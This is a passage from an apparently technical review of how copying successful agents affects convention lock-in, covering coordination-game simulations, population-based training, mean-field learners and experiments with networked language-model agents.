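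Fewer than one error-free run in a thousand failed to reach a uniform state, although the border calculation shows that mixtures can freeze. This may be because agents only played with and saw their immediate neighbours in fewer than four runs in a thousand, and when neighbourhoods are larger, a ring of 60 agents has little room for blocks long enough to freeze. Frozen mixtures could be much more common in a large population where agents have few partners and see only those nearby.

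### How many agents copy at once

Updating is synchronous if all agents revise in the same round, and asynchronous if they revise one at a time. Pestelacci, Tomassini and Luthi (2008), in *Evolution of Cooperation and Coordination in a Dynamically Networked Society*, doubted that either extreme represents real societies accurately, and mainly updated ten randomly drawn agents at a time, or 1% of their population of 1,000. A hundred of these steps counted as one round. Agents could be drawn more than once in a round, so about 37% were not drawn at all.

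In the ring simulations, the number of agents copying at once made no visible difference. Populations spent 55.8% of their time in uniform states at all-P when everyone copied in every round, and 55.9% when there was some inertia. The tie rule also had no visible effect.

Slower copying seems neither to help nor to hurt within the narrow range the study tested. Inertia never exceeded 10%, so even the slowest agents revised in nine rounds out of ten. The study did not test agents that copy only once in ten rounds or less often.

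Slower copying could matter because an error lasts until the agent next revises. Take a ring of 100 agents that play one place away and see two, where three adjacent P-players are enough to convert everyone. With a 1% chance of playing the wrong action, the average wait for three such errors is roughly:

| Chance that an agent does not revise in a given round | Errors happen only when an agent revises | Errors can happen in any round |
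|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 rounds | 10,000 rounds |
| 10% | 10,000 rounds | 7,300 rounds |
| 90% | 37,000 rounds | 70 rounds |

If errors can happen at any time, slow copying lets them accumulate, so the three agents no longer have to err in the same round. If errors happen only during revision, slow copying makes them rarer, and the population stays in all-R longer. At 10% inertia the two columns hardly differ, so a study limited to that range could not have found the effect. Which case applies to a real system depends on whether agents change their behaviour by accident only when someone updates them, or also between updates, for example when a crash restores a default setting.

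The simulations also reset scores each round, so an agent that skipped a revision still judged others by a single round when it next revised. In many real systems, by contrast, a leaderboard usually covers all the games since the last update, so copying less often also means more games per copy. The near-identical figures of 55.8% and 55.9% are therefore not evidence about slow copying based on accumulated scores.

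Accumulated scores can also be misleading because an agent may have changed its action while earning them. Suppose an agent surrounded by R-players plays R for 90 rounds and then P for 10. Its average score is 0.63. If the leaderboard lists the agent under its current action, playing P appears to have earned 0.63 when it earned nothing.

Other networks give much the same result as the ring. Roca and colleagues compared synchronous and asynchronous updating on a grid where each agent has eight neighbours, across a wide range of two-action games. Under proportional imitation, the outcomes and the path the population took to reach them were virtually identical. Under imitate the best, important differences appeared only in a small part of the range, mostly games where each player does best by doing the opposite of the other. In coordination games, the results were very similar.

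Antonioni and Tomassini (2012), in *Cooperation on Social Networks and Its Robustness*, simulated 4,000 agents on networks built to resemble human social networks, with tight groups and an average of eight partners per agent. When agents took turns copying the neighbour with the highest total score, about 95% ended up using the efficient action, averaged over a range of coordination games. Synchronous copying, where all agents update at once, did almost as well. When agents compared average scores instead of totals, asynchronous copying was again slightly better.

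These results are for fixed networks on which every agent plays all its partners. In Miękisz's models, where agents get new random partners every round, the number of agents revising at once mattered a great deal because it limited how many could act on a lucky score. Skipped meetings on a ring also produce lucky scores, so high inertia might matter there too, but the study did not test this far enough to tell.

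### The dispute over Nowak and May's simulations

The idea that synchrony can decide the outcome became well known through a different game, the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, a player scores more by defecting whatever the partner does, but both players score more if both cooperate than if both defect. Nowak and May simulated the game on a grid, with all players copying their best-scoring neighbour at the same moment. Cooperators nevertheless survived indefinitely alongside defectors, and the two formed elaborate moving patterns.

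In *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations* (1993), Huberman and Glance objected that real societies have no global clock that makes everyone act together. They repeated one of Nowak and May's simulations on a grid of 99 by 99 players, starting with a single defector in the centre. With synchronous updating, they got the same symmetrical pattern as Nowak and May. When at most one player updated at a time, everyone was defecting within about a hundred rounds. They reported that this happened whenever the starting state contained at least one defector.

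The objection was right about that game but does not apply to most others. According to Roca and colleagues, the game lies in the small region where synchrony matters under imitate the best, and the effect is "the exception rather than the rule". The game should also be kept separate from questions about conventions, because universal cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma is not a convention. Each player would gain by defecting alone, so cooperation survives only if the copying process protects it, and a change in timing can easily remove that protection.

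A less famous part of the same paper may be more relevant to agent systems. Huberman and Glance also let players update one at a time using old scores, and more cooperation survived when the delay was longer. Delay is therefore a separate variable from the number of agents revising at once, and it can be long in agent systems. For example, agents that read a leaderboard refreshed once a day may act on scores that are almost a day old. Whether delay would help P in a coordination game is an open question that a simulation could answer with little compute.

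### When copying is bound to settle

An agent is called opponent-coordinating if, whichever action it plays, it earns at least as much from a partner that plays the same action as from one that plays a different action. Cao, Riehl and Ramazi (2022), in *The lower convergence tendency of imitators compared to best responders*, proved that a network of such agents, each copying the highest earner among itself and its partners, always stops changing if the agents revise one at a time and none of them stops getting opportunities to revise. Under those conditions, they can revise in any order, fixed or random.

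The running example meets the condition:

- A P-player earns 1 from another P-player and 0 from an R-player.
- An R-player earns 0.7 from another R-player and 0.5 from a P-player.

When an agent switches from R to P, its P partners earn more and its R partners earn less. This makes P look better and R look worse to agents watching those partners, so the change tends to reinforce itself. A Prisoner's Dilemma does not meet this condition, because a defector earns more from a cooperator than from another defector, so every new cooperator raises the scores of the defectors around it.

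Some coordination games also fail the theorem's condition, such as the earlier variant in which R earns 0.99 against P. An R-player in that game earns more from a P-player than from another R-player, so the theorem gives no guarantee. Most of the coordination games in the grid simulations of Roca and colleagues are of this kind. They found that timing hardly matters in such games, which is useful because the theorem doesn't cover them.

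The theorem guarantees only that changes will stop. The population may stop at all-P, at all-R or in a frozen mixture, and the order in which agents revise can affect which of these outcomes occurs. The theorem assumes that there are no errors and that agents see exactly the partners they play with.

*Equilibration Analysis and Control of Coordinating Decision-Making Populations* proves a related result for networks that mix imitators, best responders and rational imitators. Such a population almost surely settles if there are two actions, every agent has the payoffs of a coordination game like the running example, and agents revise in random order. The proof does not extend to three or more actions.

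A fixed order can cause more trouble under other copying rules. In one of the same paper's examples, three agents are arranged in a circle and each copies the next one, regardless of scores. They start with actions A, B and A and always revise in the order 1, 2, 3. After six revisions they are back where they started, and the cycle repeats forever. A random order would almost surely have brought them to agreement. If a scheduler polls agents in a fixed sequence, it is worth simulating that sequence as well as a random one.

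### What to vary and what to record

Anyone who wants to know whether more frequent copying will trap a particular population should start by separating the things that usually change together. Four versions of the simulation are enough for a first look:

| Version | When agents copy | What the score covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All, every round | The last round |
| 2 | All, every 100th round | The last round |
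| 3 | All, every 100th round | All 100 rounds |
| 4 | Each with a 1% chance per round | All rounds since it last revised |

Comparing versions 1 and 2 shows the effect of waiting, and comparing versions 2 and 3 shows the effect of a longer record. Version 4 differs from version 3 mainly because agents no longer copy at the same moment, although their records also vary in length. Errors should work the same way in all four versions, occurring either in any round or only when an agent revises, whichever matches the real system. If that isn't clear, the simulation should be run both ways, since the difference can be as large as 70 rounds versus 37,000.

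Each version needs runs that start from all-R and runs that start from all-P. A random start mixes the question of which convention wins an even contest with the question of whether the population can leave a convention it already has. The second question is usually the one that matters to an operator worried about lock-in. If the two sets of runs still differ by the end of the system's planned operating period, the population is locked in for practical purposes, whatever would happen in the long run.

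Population size is worth varying widely, because small simulations can miss effects. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (Nowak, 2026) studied repeated games, where players can react to each other's earlier moves. It found that copying with frequent random changes led populations of 1,000 to the highest possible payoff in games where populations of 100 often fell short. The error rate had to be in a middle range, as there was little cooperation when it was very low or very high. These games differ from the running example, but it too should be tested with more than one population size and error rate.

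Stable partnerships are another assumption to test. In simulations with a form of proportional imitation, Antonioni and Tomassini moved randomly chosen agents to new places in the network. Cooperation declined as the moves became more frequent, because clusters of cooperators broke up before they could establish themselves. Payoffs should also vary within their margin of error, since changing the all-R payoff from 0.7 to 0.6 reversed the prediction for the eight-neighbour grid.

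The most direct measure of lock-in is the time until the population first leaves its starting convention. It should be counted both in rounds of play and in revisions per agent, because slow copying can look better on one count and worse on the other. Requiring all agents to agree before a convention counts as adopted is too strict for a noisy population. Nowak used separate thresholds for entering and leaving a state, so that small fluctuations would not count as changes. With similar thresholds in the running example, a population could count as having adopted P when more than 90% play it, and as having lost P when the share falls below 70%. The length of each stay then shows how often R returns. The average payoff should also be recorded, because a population that is stuck halfway can earn less than it would if every agent played R.

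Runs in which nothing happens are also informative if there are enough of them. If none of 300 independent runs leaves all-R within the period of interest, we can conclude with 95% confidence that the chance of leaving in that period is below 1%. With 30 runs, we could only conclude that it is below about 10%.

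## Copying among policies that are still being trained

In the models so far, an agent plays P or R, and copying switches an agent from one to the other. Many AI agents are instead neural networks that are still being trained. An operator copies such an agent by copying its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and the copy then keeps learning from its own experience.

As the theory assumes, scores are visible here, because the training software records them, and copies are exact. But the theory also assumes that actions and payoffs are fixed. Training keeps changing what a network does, and the reward for a policy (the rule by which an agent chooses its actions) often depends on what the other networks have learned so far. A score therefore measures how well a network does now, which can differ from how well it would do after more training or with other partners.

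### Population-based training

The best-known method of this kind is population-based training (PBT), which DeepMind researchers introduced in 2017. It trains many networks in parallel. Each has its own hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights). One cycle runs as follows:

1. Every network trains for a set interval.
2. The software tests all the networks and ranks them by score.
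3. It overwrites each network in the bottom quarter with a copy of one from the top quarter.
4. It alters the copies' hyperparameters slightly, for example by multiplying them by 0.8 or 1.25.

The ranking favours whatever has raised scores by the end of the last interval, which can lead to lower scores later. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (Dalibard and Jaderberg, 2021) gives the learning rate as an example. Lowering it usually improves performance at once, but good training schedules keep it high for a long time first. When Dalibard and Jaderberg let PBT set the learning rate for an image classifier, it lowered the rate almost from the start. Networks trained on the schedules it found classified 71.7% of test images correctly, compared with 76.6% for a hand-tuned schedule.

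Their remedy, FIRE PBT, divides the networks into groups and ranks only one group by current accuracy. In the other groups, a network ranks highly if its weights improve quickly when training continues with the next group's settings. Separate networks called evaluators run this test and pass the resulting weights to the next group if they are better than the ones it already has. FIRE PBT reached 76.5% on the image task. It relies on the assumption that, of two networks with similar scores and settings, the one improving faster will end up better.

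In *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*, Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025) regard that as a strong assumption and study the length of the interval instead. They describe two ways that frequent selection does damage.

Copying the highest-scoring networks can remove exploratory settings from the population. A network with a low learning rate refines what it already does, so it scores higher at the next ranking and replaces networks that are still exploring. The copies inherit the low learning rate, and the cycle repeats. Repeated copying also reduces diversity by filling the population with near-identical networks, even if nobody changes the settings.

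Diversity can disappear quickly. If copies always inherit the rank of the original, the best of 32 networks has 2, 4, 8, 16, 24 and then 32 descendants, counting itself, over six successive rankings. Even if every ranking were pure luck, all 32 networks would descend from a single one after roughly a hundred rankings, and a run of a billion steps with a ranking every million steps has a thousand rankings.

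### Groups that copy at different rates

MF-PBT, a method by Doulazmi and colleagues, splits 32 networks into four groups of eight. The groups select every 1, 10, 25 and 50 million steps, where a step is one action in the simulated environment. In a billion steps, the fastest group selects 1,000 times and the slowest 20 times.

When a group selects, altered copies of its best two networks replace its worst two. The next two from the bottom are open to migration, which means that a better network from another group can replace them. What migrates depends on the direction:

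- From a slower group to a faster one, the software copies both weights and hyperparameters. This brings variety back into a group that may have settled too early.
- From a faster group to a slower one, it copies only the weights, and the newcomer takes its hyperparameters from the best network in its new group. Short-sighted settings therefore can't spread to the slow groups.

The tests used simulated robots that had to learn to move. For comparison, a "random search" trained 32 networks with randomly chosen, fixed settings and no copying. The table gives the reward of the best network, averaged over the middle half of seven runs.

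| Task | Random search, 50 million steps | PBT, 50 million | Random search, 1 billion | PBT, 1 billion | MF-PBT, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 9,021 | 8,348 | 17,713 | 16,171 | 23,793 |
| Hopper | 2,437 | 2,542 | 2,498 | 2,519 | 2,819 |
| Ant | 6,858 | 6,820 | 9,050 | 7,900 | 9,654 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,906 | 4,914 | 5,503 | 5,143 | 5,837 |
| Walker2D | 3,309 | 3,822 | 7,005 | 3,870 | 9,545 |

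Short trials can make ordinary PBT look better than it is over longer training. After 50 million steps, it was level with or ahead of random search, in which networks never copy each other, on every task but Humanoid. After a billion steps, it was behind on every task but Hopper, where the two were almost equal. The change was clearest on Walker2D, where PBT gained only 48 points in the last 950 million steps while random search more than doubled its reward.

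Doulazmi and colleagues also ran ordinary PBT with all 32 networks at each of the four intervals. An interval of 50 million steps was best on Humanoid and 25 million on HalfCheetah, and most of the slower versions beat random search, which involves no copying. On these tasks, then, some copying is better than none, but the best interval is longer than a million steps and differs from task to task. MF-PBT matched or beat ordinary PBT at its best interval, without anyone having to find that interval first.

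Another experiment gave all networks the same fixed hyperparameters, so that copying could spread only weights. Ordinary PBT then beat 32 independent networks on HalfCheetah and Walker2D, so some of its benefit comes from spreading the results of lucky training runs. But it could also fall behind the independent networks, which means that loss of diversity does harm by itself. On HalfCheetah and Walker2D, PBT did worse when it also tuned the hyperparameters.

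Adding networks does not reliably help. On Humanoid, PBT did worse with 64 networks than with 32, perhaps because a larger population finds an attractive but poor solution sooner. Bringing back the best networks from earlier in the run stopped sudden drops in performance on Hopper, but on Humanoid the saved networks soon all came from the same poor solution.

*Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics* (Borghi, Im and Pareschi, 2026) presents a mathematical model that helps explain why the interval between selections matters. Weights change quickly through training, while hyperparameters change slowly through selection. If training has time to settle between selections, selection in effect depends on the average performance each hyperparameter setting eventually leads to. If one setting is best and selection is strong enough, the population's average setting then moves towards it at an exponential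 rate. This guarantee does not hold when selection happens before training has settled, because early scores may favour a different setting.

### A local optimum is not a convention

In all these experiments, each network performs its task alone, so how well one simulated robot walks does not depend on how the other 31 walk. Frequent copying can therefore leave the population at a local optimum, a solution that every small change makes worse although a very different one would be better. Doulazmi and colleagues give the example of running on one leg. This differs from lock-in to a convention because a single network that found a better gait would score higher immediately, and the next ranking would spread it, whereas a single P-player among R-players scores 0 despite having found the better action.

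Remedies for the first problem may therefore fail on the second. Suppose four groups of eight play the running example, each within its own group. The slow group has settled on P and scores 1, while a fast group has settled on R and scores 0.7. Migration copies two P-players into the fast group. Each now has one P partner out of seven and scores 0.14, while the R-players score 0.64. The newcomers rank lowest, so copies of R-players replace them at the next ranking. The same happens to the next two P-players. P would score higher only if at least five of the eight played it at the same time, so an operator would do better to replace most of a group at once.

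### Learners that adopt their neighbours' policies

In work on mean-field games, learners do affect each other's rewards. A mean-field game is a model of a large population in which each agent's reward depends on how the population as a whole is distributed, not on particular opponents. Benjamin and Abate (2023), in *Networked Communication for Decentralised Agents in Mean-Field Games*, let such agents exchange policies while they learn:

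1. Each agent gathers experience and updates its own policy.
2. It follows the new policy for a number of steps and estimates the policy's long-run reward, or return.
3. It broadcasts the policy and the estimate to all agents within a certain radius.
4. It adopts one of the policies it has received, or keeps its own. Policies with higher estimates are more likely to be chosen.
5. The agents may repeat steps 3 and 4 several times before they resume learning.

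A parameter called the temperature sets how strongly the choice in step 4 favours high estimates. If two policies have estimates of 1 and 0.7, an agent picks the first 95% of the time at a temperature of 0.1, but only 57% of the time at a temperature of 1. As the temperature approaches zero, the rule becomes "imitate the best".

Benjamin and Abate tested this on two coordination tasks in a grid world. In the gathering task, agents earned rewards for gathering anywhere. In the target task, they earned more at a target when more agents were there, so they had to agree on one target. Agents with a single round of communication learned the gathering task much faster than independent learners. In the target task, agents with the smallest broadcast radius ended up about as close to equilibrium as independent learners, judging by how much an agent could gain by changing only its own policy. But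 their returns were much higher, so Benjamin and Abate conclude that communication helped the agents find "preferable" equilibria.

This is fairly direct evidence that copying can help learners reach a better convention. But every target was rewarded by the same rule, so the task had no equivalent of R, a safer action with a lower reward. The agents also started without a convention. The experiment therefore shows that copying helps a population agree, but not that it helps a population leave an inferior convention.

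The theory in the same paper doesn't fill this gap. If agents on a fixed, connected network always adopt the policy with the highest value, they all share one policy once the number of communication rounds reaches the network's diameter (the greatest distance between any two agents). Each agent learns more accurately when there are fewer different policies, so the guarantees improve with more communication. However, the guarantees rest on the assumptions that there is only one equilibrium and that the values attached to policies are unrelated to how good the policies are.

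Later versions extend the method to larger problems. In *Networked Communication for Mean-Field Games with Function Approximation and Empirical Mean-Field Estimation* (2024), agents broadcast neural-network parameters and learn faster than both independent agents and a population trained by one central learner. *Networked Communication for Decentralised Cooperative Agents in Mean-Field Control* (2025) reports the same advantage for agents that share a common goal. These agents still compare policies by individual return, because the population's average return would not distinguish between policies. In a game like the running example, comparing individual returns could favour the wrong convention, because an individual earns more with R when the population is evenly divided.

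Several rounds of communication have the same effect as letting agents see further. Suppose agents on a ring play with and hear from only their adjacent neighbours, estimate returns accurately, and always adopt the policy with the highest estimate. A block of three P-players among R-players stays frozen with one round, as before, but grows with two. In the first round, the P-player at the edge of the block copies the middle player's policy and its estimate of 1. In the second, the R-player just outside the block receives this estimate and adopts P.

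But the agents then go back to learning, which has the opposite effect. The new P-player has one neighbour of each kind, so its best response is R. Suppose an agent in this position takes 20 rounds on average to learn this and switch back. Each exchange of policies moves the edge of the block outwards by one place, and learning moves it inwards by one place every 20 rounds. A long block of P therefore grows if the agents exchange policies more often than every 20 rounds, and shrinks if they exchange them less often.

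In the running example, frequent copying helps the efficient convention because it counteracts the agents' own learning, which alone would lead agents at the border back to R. In population-based training, frequent copying did harm because better solutions came from what networks learned on their own, and copying cut this learning short. Before changing the copying interval, an operator therefore needs to know whether the agents' own learning leads toward or away from the better solution.

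### Sparse and full connection

Experiments on which agents should share results seem to contradict the finding that seeing more agents' results helps. Adjodah, Calacci and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Communication Topologies Between Learning Agents in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied evolution strategies, in which many agents try slightly altered versions of a policy and then move towards the versions that earned most. Usually every agent uses everyone's results. When 1,000 agents instead used only the results of their neighbours on a random network, rewards rose on all five movement tasks, by 10% on one, by 18% on another and from 762 to 6,847 on a third. On one task, 1,000 agents on a random network did as well as 3,000 fully connected ones.

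These agents blended their neighbours' results instead of copying a single neighbour, although the software occasionally copied the best agent's weights to all the agents. An earlier study, *Improved Learning in Evolution Strategies via Sparser Inter-Agent Network Topologies* (2017), found that the best network was very sparse.

Whether sparse connection helps depends on the task. Nisioti, Mahaut and colleagues (2022), in *Social Network Structure Shapes Innovation*, had groups of ten learners combine elements to make new ones. The learners shared records of their experience, not their policies. With only one path to follow, nearly all groups found the best solution, however they were connected. Another task had two paths that each led to a dead end, and the best solution required combining elements from both. The share of groups in which at least one learner found it was:

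| Connection | Success |
|---|---|
| Pairs whose members sometimes visit other pairs | 65% |
| Ring | 20% |
| Everyone connected | 0% |

Groups that shared nothing were not significantly worse than the visiting pairs, so the clearest result is that full connection did harm.

In these tasks, the learners have to discover a good solution, and sharing everything makes them all search in the same place. On the ring, at least one agent already uses P, and the others only need to see that it does better. Letting agents see more of the population can therefore help a better convention spread while making it less likely that anyone discovers one. Spreading matters more than discovery when an operator already knows which convention is better, as with a new message format.

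### A population of imitators as one learner

Premature agreement can be described more exactly because, under some copying rules, a whole population behaves like a single reinforcement learner. Soma, Bouteiller and colleagues (2024) proved this for two rules in *The Hive Mind is a Single Reinforcement Learning Agent*. In the simpler rule, each agent looks at another agent at random and copies it with a probability equal to the other agent's latest payoff, which lies between 0 and 1.

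Let *x* be the share of P-players, and let *p* and *r* be the current average payoffs of P and R. In one round of copying:

- A share *x*(1 − *x*)*p* of the population switches from R to P.
- A share *x*(1 − *x*)*r* switches from P to R.
- The share of P-players therefore changes by *x*(1 − *x*)(*p* − *r*).

Cross learning is a simple rule for a single learner, which here plays P with probability *x*. A reward makes the learner more likely to repeat the action that earned it. After playing P, the learner raises *x* by (1 − *x*) times the reward, and after playing R, it lowers *x* by *x* times the reward. On average, *x* changes by *x*(1 − *x*)(*p* − *r*), exactly as in the population. This is the replicator equation, a standard model of evolution. *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation* (2024) connects the same equation to a rule under which agents copy only those with a higher latest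 payoff.

The other rule is based on honeybees choosing a nest site. After visiting a site, a bee advertises it for longer if it is better, and other bees follow the first advertisement they meet. The swarm therefore learns which site is best without any bee comparing two.

A single learner that takes large steps may commit to an action after a few lucky rewards. Once its probability of trying another action reaches zero, it never finds out what reward that action would have given. The same happens in a population when no agent plays the action any more. In the bee model, each agent's influence on the population is proportional to one over the number of agents, so a small population behaves like a learner that takes large steps. In simulations with ten sites and noisy estimates of their quality, 500 bees were enough to settle on the best site, while much smaller swarms often settled on a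 worse one. With pure imitation, the swarm also could not abandon its choice if conditions changed later.

Larger populations and occasional random trials are therefore good protection when agents choose separately, but they are not enough for a convention. In a coordination game, the equivalent single learner is in effect playing against copies of itself. If it plays P half the time, *p* is 0.5 and *r* is 0.6, so the probability of P falls to 47.5% after one step and keeps falling. As under proportional imitation, P spreads only if its starting share is above 58%, however large the population is.

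The proofs apply to very large populations in which everyone can meet everyone, so they don't cover the imitate-the-best rule on a ring, where P can spread from three agents. They also don't show that imitation is equivalent to every kind of reinforcement learning. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) contrasts imitation, which follows short-term success, with learning that aims at long-term payoff. The single learner in the proofs does not plan ahead, so the contrast still holds for learners that do.

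### Conventions among reinforcement learners

Learners can also get stuck in a convention without any copying. Köster, McKee and colleagues (2020), in *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences*, put 24 agents in a field of berries. An agent earned a reward of 2 for eating a berry of its favourite colour and 1 for any other. Berries ripened faster when more of the field shared their colour, so a field of a single colour fed everyone best, and any colour could become the convention. Agents could change the colour of unripe berries, but this took time away from eating. Each agent trained its own network on its own experience.

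When the field began all yellow, agents with four different favourite colours left it yellow. When all 24 agents preferred red, they also left it yellow and so stayed in an inferior convention, although a red field would have given each of them twice as much reward per berry. Switching was difficult because every episode began with a yellow field, which the agents would have had to replant each time.

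When the field began with equal numbers of five colours, the agents also fell short of a full convention. Even when they all had the same favourite, the leading colour's share stopped rising at about 58%. From then on, each agent did better by eating and leaving the planting to others. (The 58% matches the threshold in the running example only by coincidence.) With four equal groups that preferred different colours, the agents kept replanting each other's berries and earned the least.

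In longer runs with unequal groups, agents did give up their own favourites. Eleven of the 24 preferred red, and the other groups had five, four and four members. Each group first planted its own colour, but the group that preferred blue later switched to red, followed by the group that preferred yellow. The agents that preferred red were a minority of the population, but they drew others into their convention because they were the largest group. In another experiment, eight agents shifted the field towards their colour against sixteen others when they valued it highly enough. Populations also occasionally switched conventions during training, so a convention among learners may not last even if it looks settled.

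Changing partners can help learners escape a poor outcome in some games. In *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations*, McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin (2021) simulated 1,000 learners that never copied each other. After each encounter, a learner adjusted its strategy in the direction that would have earned more against that partner. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, most fixed pairs ended up defecting, while learners that changed partners every time all came to cooperate. This result depended on the learners starting with varied strategies, and changing partners would not have helped if they had all begun by always defecting.

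The running example looks less promising. When a P-player meets an R-player, their payoffs add up to 0.5, which is less than the 0.7 that each R-player earns when two of them meet. McAvoy and colleagues found that in Prisoner's Dilemmas and coordination games with this feature, neither fixed nor changing partners reliably led to the best payoff.

Rewards that change with a policy's success can also free learners from a local optimum. In *Malthusian Reinforcement Learning*, Leibo, Perolat and colleagues (2019) created a game in which young clams choose where to settle. They get a small reward for settling at once and a larger one for swimming to distant feeding grounds. Agents trained alone always learned to settle at once, and even adding a reward for curiosity did not consistently lead them to the feeding grounds. In another version, successful populations grew. Clams that settled too close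 together received no reward, so crowding drove them outwards until they found the better places. Agents trained this way went straight to the feeding grounds even when tested alone.

Crowding works here because each additional agent makes the poor solution less attractive. The opposite is true of a convention, so growth would strengthen an inferior one.

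## Testing whether language-model agents copy success

An agent built on a language model need not follow any of the rules in the theory. If its prompt lists the neighbours' actions and scores, it may copy the top scorer, follow the majority, work out a best response or ignore the list. The results for "imitate the best" apply only if the agent copies the top scorer, so researchers have to test whether it does.

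Most experiments on copying use search problems, in which group members look for a good solution and can see what some of the others have found. A good solution benefits the first agent to find it, whatever the others do. These experiments can therefore show whether agents copy success and how quickly copying makes them alike, but not whether they would get stuck in a convention like all-R.

### Fast and slow networks

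Lazer and Friedman simulated groups of problem solvers in *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation* (2007). An agent copied the whole solution of a more successful neighbour, and tried small changes of its own only when no neighbour was doing better. In a densely connected group, a fairly good solution soon reached everyone, and all further search started from that solution. Sparsely connected groups improved more slowly but ended up with better solutions to complex problems.

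*Collaborative learning in networks* (Mason and Watts, 2012) found the opposite with people. In 256 online experiments, groups of 16 searched a hidden landscape for its highest point, and each person saw the guesses and payoffs of three others. Groups earned more on networks with shorter paths between members, even when the landscape was complex. Mason and Watts attributed the difference to participants copying only partly and imprecisely, which left the group with enough variety to keep searching.

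Simulations in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* (Barkoczi and Galesic, 2016) help reconcile the two results. Slow networks did better when agents copied the member with the highest payoff, while fast networks did better when agents copied the most common solution among their contacts. An operator therefore has to find out how agents copy before deciding how densely to connect them.

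### Pauses between contacts

How often people see each other's work also matters. In *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence*, Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018) asked people in groups of three to find the shortest route through 25 cities on a map. Everyone had 17 attempts at each map. In some groups, members saw each other's routes in every round. In others, they saw them in every third round or never.

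| Contact | Trials in which the group found the shortest route | Different routes tried per group |
|---|---|---|
| Every round | 33.3% | 21.4 |
| Every third round | 48.3% | 27.5 |
| Never | 44.1% | 30.5 |

Groups with intermittent contact found the best route more often than groups in constant contact, and their average route was just as good. Compared with people working alone, they had a better average route but didn't find the best one significantly more often. Even the person in the lead improved more in rounds with contact, because the others' worse routes contained good stretches that the leader had missed.

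The advantage of intermittent contact disappeared when people could save their best route and reload it with one click. The three success rates, in the same order as before, were then 39.1%, 39.3% (intermittent contact) and 38.1%. People who could return to a saved route explored less while they were apart, so they had less to learn from each other when they met. Many language-model agents keep a record of their best result in the prompt or in a file, so pauses in contact may not help them much unless something also makes them explore.

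The timing of copying can matter as well as its frequency. In the simulations of *Copy or collaborate?* (2025), groups worked on solutions together before they started copying. After even one round of collaboration, fully connected groups did better than groups connected in a line, both on average and in their best solution. Early copying also did harm in population-based training, where it reduced diversity before agents had found enough worth copying.

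### Sixteen language-model agents on eight networks

He, Kuhlman and Deng (2026), in *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments*, reran the Mason and Watts experiment with language-model agents on the same eight networks. In each game, 16 agents searched a grid of 101 by 101 cells for 15 rounds. Payoffs ran from 0 to 100, and only one peak reached 100. A round had three steps:

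1. Every agent chose a cell at the same time as the others.
2. It learned what that cell paid.
3. Before the next round, it received the full history of its own guesses and payoffs and those of its three neighbours.

The prompt told each agent to maximise its own total payoff over the 15 rounds. It described the network but did not tell the agents to copy or coordinate.

He and colleagues used 20 landscapes at each of three levels of difficulty. Five kinds of agent played every landscape on every network, for 480 games per kind and 2,400 in all. Two kinds ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, with prompts that differed by one sentence. Two others were Bayesian search programs, which fit a smooth surface to all the payoffs they have seen and choose the next cell based on its estimated payoff and the uncertainty of that estimate. The fifth kind guessed at random throughout.

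The table leaves out the random guessers and adds people from 232 of the original games. The ranges in the first two rows cover the three levels of difficulty. The people played on different landscapes, so their payoffs are not comparable.

| | Language model, default prompt | Language model, told to start at random | Bayesian search | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average payoff in the last round | 84–91 | 93–97 | 97–100 | – |
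| Games in which the group found a payoff of at least 99 | 25–54% | 62–76% | 91–99% | – |
| Guesses close to a neighbour's last guess | 77% | 86% | 74–75% | 54% |
| Average distance between agents in the last round, in cells | 2–3 | 2–3 | 2–3 | 10 |
| Correlation between an agent's copying and its payoff | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.87–0.90 | 0.69 |

Language-model groups lost nearly all their variety. Agents told to start at random began an average of more than 40 cells apart, about as far as people did, and ended within 2 to 3 cells of each other. In 24% to 38% of their games, nobody had found a payoff of 99 by the end, so these groups had converged on a lesser peak or just short of the top. The Bayesian programs converged just as tightly but had usually found the top, so tight convergence is a problem only when it happens before the group finds the top.

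For agents told to start at random, moving from the network with the longest paths to the one with the shortest raised the average payoff over the whole game by about 2.3 points. Both Bayesian programs also gained, while agents with the default prompt showed no clear effect. None of the four did relatively better on slow networks when the landscape was harder, although Lazer and Friedman's simulations suggest they would. By the last round, the network no longer made a difference for any of them, because agents all searching the same spot have little new information to share.

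The extra sentence, which told agents to choose their first guess uniformly at random, raised the average payoff by 9.4 points, more than three times the gap between the networks. Without it, the agents chose the exact centre of the grid in 7,677 of 7,680 first guesses.

Sixteen copies of the same model with the same prompt made the same first choice, so the group learned no more from its first round than a single agent would have. A rough calculation shows how much this reduced the group's chance of finding a good cell in that round. On the hardest landscapes, about 5% of cells have a payoff of 80 or more. If 16 agents guess independently at random, there is a 56% chance that at least one of them finds such a cell. If all 16 choose the centre, and the centre is no better than other cells, the chance is 5%. On the easiest landscapes, where about 20% of cells have a payoff that high, the chances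 are 97% and 20%.

The same could happen with message formats. If every agent's model defaults to the older format, all the agents start with R, and they can't learn by copying each other that P has a higher payoff, because none of them uses it. An operator can easily fix this by assigning P to a group of agents that play with each other.

These results come from one model with one prompt at a medium reasoning setting. A stronger model might predict that the other agents will also pick the centre, and so choose a different starting point.

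### Measuring copying

He and colleagues conclude that the language-model agents copied positions largely without regard to payoff. Their figures are consistent with that conclusion but do not establish it.

In the study, a guess counts as copying if it lies within three cells of any neighbour's previous guess, whatever that neighbour earned. This works well while agents are spread out, because random guessers meet the condition less than 1% of the time. But once the whole group sits within 2 to 3 cells, an agent that repeats its own last guess will usually count as a copier. The 86% therefore includes many rounds in which agents may have copied nobody.

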